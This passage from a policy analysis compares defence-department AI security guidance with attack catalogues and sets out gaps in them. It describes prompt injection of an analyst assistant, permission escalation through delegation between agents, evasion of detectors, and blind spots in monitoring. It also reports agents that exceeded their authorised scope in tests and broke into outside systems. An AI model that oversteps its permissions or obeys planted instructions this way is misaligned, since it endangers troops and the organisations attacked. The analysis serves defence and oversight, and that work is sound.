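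DoD's alternative is continuous authorization, under which a system stays authorized as long as its owner keeps showing that the required measures, such as active cyber defence and continuous monitoring, are working. In its 2025 guide, DoD said it had not yet defined the special criteria for AI. A year later, the Department of War's library listed criteria for ordinary software teams that build security checks into each release, but none specifically for AI.

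The Department of War (2025) also introduced a broader change, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, on 24 September 2025, ten weeks after the second version of the guide. The department criticised the earlier framework for relying too much on "static checklists and manual processes" and promised automated monitoring in place of "snapshot in time" assessments. The construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Automated monitoring begins when a system is onboarded, and dashboards then show the system's condition in real time.

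DoD wrote its AI guide for the earlier framework, and the guide's four phases don't match the construct's five. The library still listed the instruction behind the earlier framework in July 2026, so an owner may have to satisfy both the framework and the construct. One of the construct's ten principles is to track the controls that matter most. For AI, choosing those controls requires knowing which attacks each control stops, and DoD's tables don't show that.

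Automated monitoring works well for facts that software can read. A dashboard could raise an alarm within minutes if someone restored the assistant's message tool or if the fingerprint of the detector's file changed. But the dashboard can't show that the detector has begun to miss painted tanks, because the detector draws no box around a tank it misses, so nothing triggers an alarm. If the contractor retrains the detector four times a year and the army holds one field test a year with painted vehicles, three of the four versions fly without that test, even if the dashboard checks the drone's software every hour.

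For AI, it would be better to combine continuous monitoring with reviews triggered by specific events. DoD already asks for scans whenever a team adds a model to a system, and for a new authorization if the risk changes. An owner could also review the system when an agent gets a new tool or when a new catalogue entry applies to the system.

Checking every system whenever the catalogue gains an entry would take a lot of staff time. ATLAS gained roughly 30 entries between November 2025 and summer 2026, or about three a month. An organisation with 200 AI systems would therefore have 600 checks to do each month, which would take 200 hours at 20 minutes each. If all three new techniques apply only to agents and 20 of the systems are agents, the checks would take 20 hours. Sorting the systems this way requires an up-to-date inventory of which models can use which tools.

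Congress has set a slower timetable for its own assessment programme. According to Basumallik and colleagues, section 1533 of the 2026 act gives the department until June 2027 to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. The assistant could easily meet that threshold, but a detector with 60 trained operators would not, even though the detector's mistakes are more likely to kill someone.

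## Gaps that recur

Some gaps in attack catalogues come from the compiler's focus, so more frequent updates would not close them. A compiler thinking of language models may leave out attacks on cameras, and one writing for network staff may leave out attacks that target the human operator. Comparing two official lists entry by entry is a simple way to find such omissions.

### Section 1512 and the Defense Department's guide

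In section 1512, the U.S. Congress named seven threats specific to AI that the department's policy must address. One is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to ignore its owner's restrictions. The table lists the seven beside the nearest entries in the department's 2025 guide.

| Threat named in section 1512 | Nearest entry in the guide | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain attacks | Compromise of hardware, data, software or the model in the supply chain | Close |
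| Model extraction | "Extract Model" and several related entries | Close |
| Model tampering | Logic corruption in development, "Erode Model Integrity" in use | Loose |
| Data leakage | Model inversion, membership inference, exfiltration through queries | Loose |
| Adversarial prompt injection | "Injection Attacks" | Loose |
| Model serialization attacks | None by name | Missing |
| Model jailbreaks | None | Missing |

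The DoD guide can list a control against an attack that is missing from its list of threats. It has no threat entry for serialization, but it lists SC-18(4), which prevents code from running automatically, for models in development and in use. An owner who applied this control properly would have some protection without knowing the attack's name. The nearest control for jailbreaks is probably output filtering (SI-15). A filter might catch a forbidden answer, but nothing in the list of threats would prompt a tester to try to provoke one.

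Loose matches can be harder to notice than missing entries. For example, data leakage includes an assistant showing a secret paragraph to an uncleared analyst who asked an ordinary question. DoD's nearest entries all involve someone deliberately trying to extract secrets from a model, so an assessor could check off all of them without ever testing an ordinary question.

The comparison is also needed in the other direction. DoD's four threat tables contain 31 entries, or 28 if the three that appear in two phases are each counted once.

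| Match in section 1512 | Entries | Threats in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Close | 2 | Supply chain compromise, model extraction |
| Loose | 13 | Model poisoning, unauthorized access to data or models, data access attacks, access through a query interface, exfiltration through that interface, model inversion, eroded model integrity, theft of intellectual property, injection attacks, full model access, proxy models, replicated models, membership inference |
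| Missing: attacks | 4 | Evasion, denial of service, chaff, cost harvesting |
| Missing: weaknesses and ways in | 5 | Misconfiguration (once in development and once in use), broken authentication, physical access, access through a product that contains AI |
| Missing: the attacker's preparations | 3 | Discovering the model's family, discovering what categories it uses, verifying the attack |
| Missing: the owner's decision | 1 | Continued training after deployment |

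Another reader might sort a few entries differently. Most of the nine entries in the last three rows are not attacks specific to AI, so Congress had little reason to name them. The four missing attacks are more important gaps, and evasion is the most important of them.

Congress didn't use the word "poisoning" in section 1512 either, but poisoning fits fairly well under tampering or supply chain attacks, and the section also calls for standards that protect systems "against corruption and unauthorized manipulation". According to Crowell & Moring, the companion section on contractors, 1513, covers data poisoning explicitly. Evasion is harder to fit under any of the seven names, because an adversary can evade a system by, for example, painting its own tank, without tampering with anything the department owns.

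The omission may make little legal difference, because the policy must protect against threats specific to AI, "including" the seven, which makes the list a set of examples. The secretary can therefore add evasion without asking Congress, and arguably must. But a contractor who wants to show compliance will probably start with the seven named threats and may stop there.

Section 1512 lists prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attacks on language models, so it suits the assistant better than the detector. DoD's list, which takes its threats from an older edition of ATLAS, covers the detector's problems better. An official responsible for both systems needs both lists. Most of these gaps could be closed with little effort by adding serialization and jailbreaks to the guide, giving prompt injection a clearer name, and adding evasion and poisoning to the department's policy.

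### Two comparisons of published frameworks

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a project in which staff from companies such as Google, Amazon and IBM write security guidance. CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025) reviews the main frameworks and concludes that most are better for identifying risks than for deciding what to do about them. Organisations that follow NIST's guidance learn which risks they face, but often struggle to reduce them. A catalogue from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lists more than 1,000 risks but gives very little advice on mitigation. By contrast, defenders can act on OWASP's top ten for language models at once, but it covers only one kind of AI.

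ATLAS links mitigations to techniques, so the reviewers' further claim that it lacks defensive countermeasures is too harsh. But those mitigations are general advice, and an owner still has to turn them into controls that an assessor can check.

Two official documents on zero trust don't cover its use with AI. Zero trust is the practice of checking every request for access, even when it comes from inside the network. CoSAI points out that the zero trust model of CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, explicitly excludes recommendations on AI, and DoD states that its guide doesn't address how zero trust applies to AI systems. This omission is serious for agents because a manipulated assistant sends its requests from inside the network with a valid account, so each one may look legitimate. Owners need a design guide for agents' identities and permissions more than another entry in an attack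 list. CoSAI now has a group working on zero trust.

Testing is also complicated, according to the review, because the same model can give different answers to the same question, depending on its settings, a random number and the earlier conversation. If the assistant obeys a certain planted report 5% of the time, a tester who tries the report once will miss the problem 95% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, she needs 59 independent attempts, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A mapping that records "tested" without the number of attempts therefore gives little information about an attack on a language model.

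Chang and colleagues published the other comparison in December 2025. In it, Cisco, a vendor, rates rivals against its own framework, and the table shows only the rivals' ratings.

| Feature | ATLAS | NIST taxonomy | OWASP | AI companies' guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | No | Partial | No | Partial |
| AI security | Yes | Partial | Yes | Partial |
| Lifecycle scope | Partial | Yes | Partial | Partial |
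| Several agents and tools | No | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Several kinds of data | No | Partial | No | Partial |
| Supply chain | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Unified integration | No | Partial | No | No |

Of the 28 ratings, 17 are "partial". The appendix gives reasons for the ratings but no scoring rule, so others cannot reproduce them to check the result. At least one rating looks out of date. ATLAS gets "no" for agents and tools, although three months earlier MITRE had added techniques for poisoning an agent's memory and misusing its tools. Chang and colleagues explain that ATLAS is weak on coordination among agents. That may be fair, but "partial" would have described the whole row better.

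Cisco's framework has an objective called "Adversarial Evasion", but none of the entries under it, such as "Targeted Model Fingerprinting" and "Defense-Aware Payloads", mentions altered images. A turret painted to evade recognition would probably belong under "Image Manipulation" (part of goal hijacking) or "Sensor Spoofing", so a ministry's tester who looked under evasion would not find it.

According to both Cisco's and CoSAI's comparisons, existing frameworks leave defenders to work out the controls themselves. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews, because a Cisco employee co-led the group that wrote CoSAI's. Both groups also wrote for companies, and neither examined DoD's guide.

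Some of the organisations are trying to bring their frameworks together. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, describes a forum called MOSAIC whose founders include NIST, OWASP and CoSAI. MITRE and the Defense Department aren't listed as founders, so any common vocabulary the forum produces might not match the one military assessors use.

### Attacks that the lists leave out

Gaps appear when developers connect a model to tools, memory or other models. Smith and Ingram cite a 2023 flaw in LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software, that could let an attacker run any code. They also cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could have let attackers extract data through the documents the model consults. The Copilot flaw became public in mid-2025, shortly before DoD issued a guide with no threat entry for agents, tools or memory.

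The department already has such systems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, gives a total of 378 reported AI uses in the department as of February. The examples the auditors examined include target recognition and agents.

New entries would close most of this gap, and DoD could take many of them from ATLAS. Groups of agents also require owners to apply existing controls differently. Suppose an administrator has removed the assistant's message tool, but the assistant can ask a scheduling agent to send a message for it. A planted report can still get unit positions sent out, even though each agent has sensible permissions. Chang and colleagues list this as "Permission Escalation via Delegation". To prevent it, the scheduling agent would have to check the original requester's permissions rather than rely on its own.

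Another gap concerns physical and electronic attacks on sensors, in which the enemy interferes with the camera, radar or navigation signal a model depends on. The public evidence is thin. Smith and Ingram warn that altering a sensor, or the step that rescales its readings, could bias a model's output, but they cite no incident.

As a simplified example, suppose that a program rescales each picture from a heat camera so that the brightest point becomes 1. A tank reads 120 and the ground around it 100, so they become 1 and 0.83. If the enemy lights a burner that reads 1,200 in view of the camera, the tank becomes 0.10 and the ground 0.083, and the difference between them shrinks to a tenth of what it was. An operator could turn up the contrast and still find the tank, but a detector trained on ordinary pictures might miss it.

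DoD lists "Physical Environment Access" but has no entry for jamming, dazzling or false signals. Cisco's framework has a single subtechnique for sensor spoofing, and its title mentions only audio and visual signals, so radar and satellite navigation have no obvious place. A new entry would help, especially if it referred to the lists that electronic warfare staff already keep. Those staff know how to jam and protect sensors but may not know how the detector rescales its images, while the contractor who does know may never have encountered jamming.

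In operator deception, the enemy uses the system's output to mislead the person who reads it. Smith and Ingram describe attackers who might flood a system with false reports to erode trust in it, but they cite no field case. In a hypothetical example, the enemy puts out decoy tanks for ten nights and the detector reports them every time. On the eleventh night it correctly reports a real tank, but the operator has stopped believing it and doesn't look.

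An attack list could include the use of decoys to erode operators' trust in an AI's alarms, but a security control against it would be hard to assess. According to a definition in DoD's glossary, there is currently no method to measure users' trust in AI. Testers can still measure operators' behavior, for example by running an exercise and comparing the share of real alarms that operators investigate before and after a week of decoys. If the share fell from 95% to 60%, the unit would know that it had a problem. An exercise and training plan would therefore close this gap, with a short catalogue entry so that testers know they need one.

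### Attacks that the listed controls don't stop

The list of attacks covers captured hardware better than the controls do. The guide's threats include physical access and full access to a model, and an enemy who recovers a crashed drone gains both. DoD lists tamper resistance (SR-9) among the controls for design and acquisition, but not among those for deployment and use. The documented cases come from laboratories. They include reading unencrypted traffic inside a computer and, in research that Smith and Ingram cite, extracting models through side channels (indirect signs of what a processor is doing).

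Encrypting the weights stored on a drone gives limited protection. The drone has to decrypt them to use them, so an enemy who recovers it while it is still running may be able to read them. If the drone must also be able to restart without radio contact, it has to carry the key, so whoever has the drone also has the key, though it may be inside a protected chip.

If the drone erased its key as soon as it lost contact, an enemy could disable the detector by jamming the radio, which is much easier than capturing the drone. A compromise would be to erase the key after a set time without contact, such as two hours. A shorter period of jamming would then do no harm, and an enemy who took longer than that to reach the wreck and read the weights would find them encrypted. The right interval depends on the mission, so closing the gap would take a new control, or an enhancement of SR-9, that requires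 the owner to state the interval and test the erasure.

A disconnected drone is a problem even if nobody captures it, because the army can't remove a faulty model from it. A similar control could give each model an expiry date, after which the drone would fly with its camera but without the detector. During a long campaign, this might disable a detector that still worked.

Other attacks have an entry in the catalogue, but nobody has a reliable control for them. Evasion is the clearest documented case. DoD lists it among the threats to monitoring and tells organisations to "have means to defend against adversarial tactics meant to misdirect monitoring", but doesn't say what those means are. Adding a numbered control called "protection against evasion" would give assessors another item to check without making systems any safer.

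Until researchers find something better, the most useful document for this gap is a statement of operating limits. For the detector, it could forbid treating an empty screen as proof that a valley is clear, and require a second source before a column advances. These limits slow operations, and a commander in a hurry will be tempted to ignore them. But they would protect troops against a paint pattern that nobody has seen before, which testing against known patterns cannot guarantee.

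### Missing field tests and divided responsibility

A catalogue entry may rest on laboratory evidence alone. Smith and Ingram write that academic attacks on AI are often remote from operational conditions and may fail in the real world. In one documented case, the desert experiment with the Jeep, the patches worked when applied digitally but not in the drone videos. Defences have the same problem, since a filter that removes digital patches may not work against a physical one, such as a dusty tarpaulin.

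A ministry needs reports of field tests attached to the entry for each attack, because neither a new entry nor a new control would supply the missing evidence. DoD says that organisations need to test AI in an environment that represents contested operations. Smith and Ingram describe a three-part method that covers resistance to attacks on the AI, the ordinary cybersecurity of the AI component, and performance in a contested environment unlike the one in which developers built the system. A report on the detector should also state the height, distance, light, vehicle and model version. Otherwise, an official might rely on a test at 40 metres for a drone that flies at 120 metres. DARPA's SABER programme may produce such reports, if the department can release them.

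Responsibility for an AI system may be split among the company that supplies the model, the organisation that hosts it and the people who use it. CoSAI cites Samsung engineers who pasted secret source code into ChatGPT for help finding errors. This gave the code to an outside company, and Samsung could no longer control what happened to it, even though no attacker had broken in and the service had worked as offered.

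The department's August 2026 instruction on AI-assisted software covers much of this case. According to MeriTalk, developers may enter non-public information into a generative AI service only if it runs on the department's own systems and the department has approved it. Suppliers must guarantee by contract that they won't share government data and prompts or use them to train models for others. The instruction also makes developers fully accountable for the security of code that AI writes. These rules are for software development, and analysts who use the assistant need similar ones.

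For an assistant built on a commercial model, the division of work might look like this:

| Task | Who can do it | What the others need |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the pretraining text for poison | Supplier | Evidence of what the supplier checked |
| Install repaired software around the model | Host | The date and version |
| Decide which tools the assistant needs | The unit that uses it | A list that the host can enforce |
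| Keep prompts and answers after an incident | Host | Access for investigators |
| Replace a faulty model | Supplier and host together | Warning, and a tested older version |

Everyone may know about an attack and still expect somebody else to deal with it, so a contract and a table like this one would close the gap better than adding another attack to a taxonomy. Crowell & Moring expect the framework under section 1513 to apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. One system could have a different firm for each of those roles, and the department would have to state which of the four acts first.

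Responsibility can also be unclear inside the department. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an auditors' survey of ten AI projects, in which officials from three said they didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so these systems may still be monitored. GAO recommended that the department's chief AI office define roles and responsibilities in its forum for resolving such issues.

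### Harm without an adversary

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that some of their agents had exceeded their authorised scope during tests and broken into outside organisations' systems. Nobody had planted a prompt injection or poisoned the training data to make them do it. People disagree about whether an attack taxonomy should include such cases.

One view is that security taxonomies should also cover failures without an attacker, because the harm and many of the controls are the same. If an AI assistant sends unit positions to the wrong person, the troops are in equal danger whether an enemy planted a report or the assistant chose a bad way to finish its task. Removing the assistant's message tool prevents both. Chang and colleagues combine security and safety in one framework and argue that adversaries exploit weaknesses in both. Government policy sometimes combines them too. *Trump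 Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that, under "assurance", the directive calls for AI systems that are reliable and controllable as well as protected from unauthorised interference. DoD's list of threats already includes accidental changes to data and models.

The other answer is that a failure counts as an attack only if an adversary caused it. CoSAI puts safety, bias and false answers outside its scope, although it considers them important. The NIST taxonomy also leaves out failures without an adversary. One good reason is that most taxonomies sort attacks by what the attacker wants, knows or controls, so they have no place for an agent that oversteps on its own. The response also differs. When analysts find a planted report, they search the archive for more, because an enemy whose first report fails will try another. If there was no enemy, that search wastes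 time, and the developer should look at the agent's training and instructions instead. Counting both kinds of failure together would also make it harder to tell whether enemy activity was rising.

Even a framework that includes safety may lack a suitable category for these incidents. The safety part of Cisco's framework consists of 25 categories of harmful content, from profanity to bad medical advice, and its other entries describe what attackers do. An agent that breaks into a server without anyone's encouragement fits neither part well.

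A separate list of hazards that refers to the same controls as the attack catalogue would probably work best. The attack taxonomy could then keep its definitions, and an owner choosing controls for an agent would consult both lists. Some of the necessary paperwork already exists, since DoD requires a security agreement when an AI system interacts with another system outside its boundary, partly to keep defenders from mistaking the AI's normal activity for an intruder's. If an agent goes beyond that agreement, defenders should at first treat it as an intruder, whatever the cause.

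Incident report forms should let units leave the cause open. An analyst who finds that an AI assistant has sent out unit positions may need weeks to establish whether a planted report was responsible. If the form lists only types of attack, she has to guess, and a wrong guess could send investigators to search the archive for a planted report while the assistant repeats the same mistake elsewhere. If she can choose "cause unknown", she can report the incident on the first day and update the entry later.
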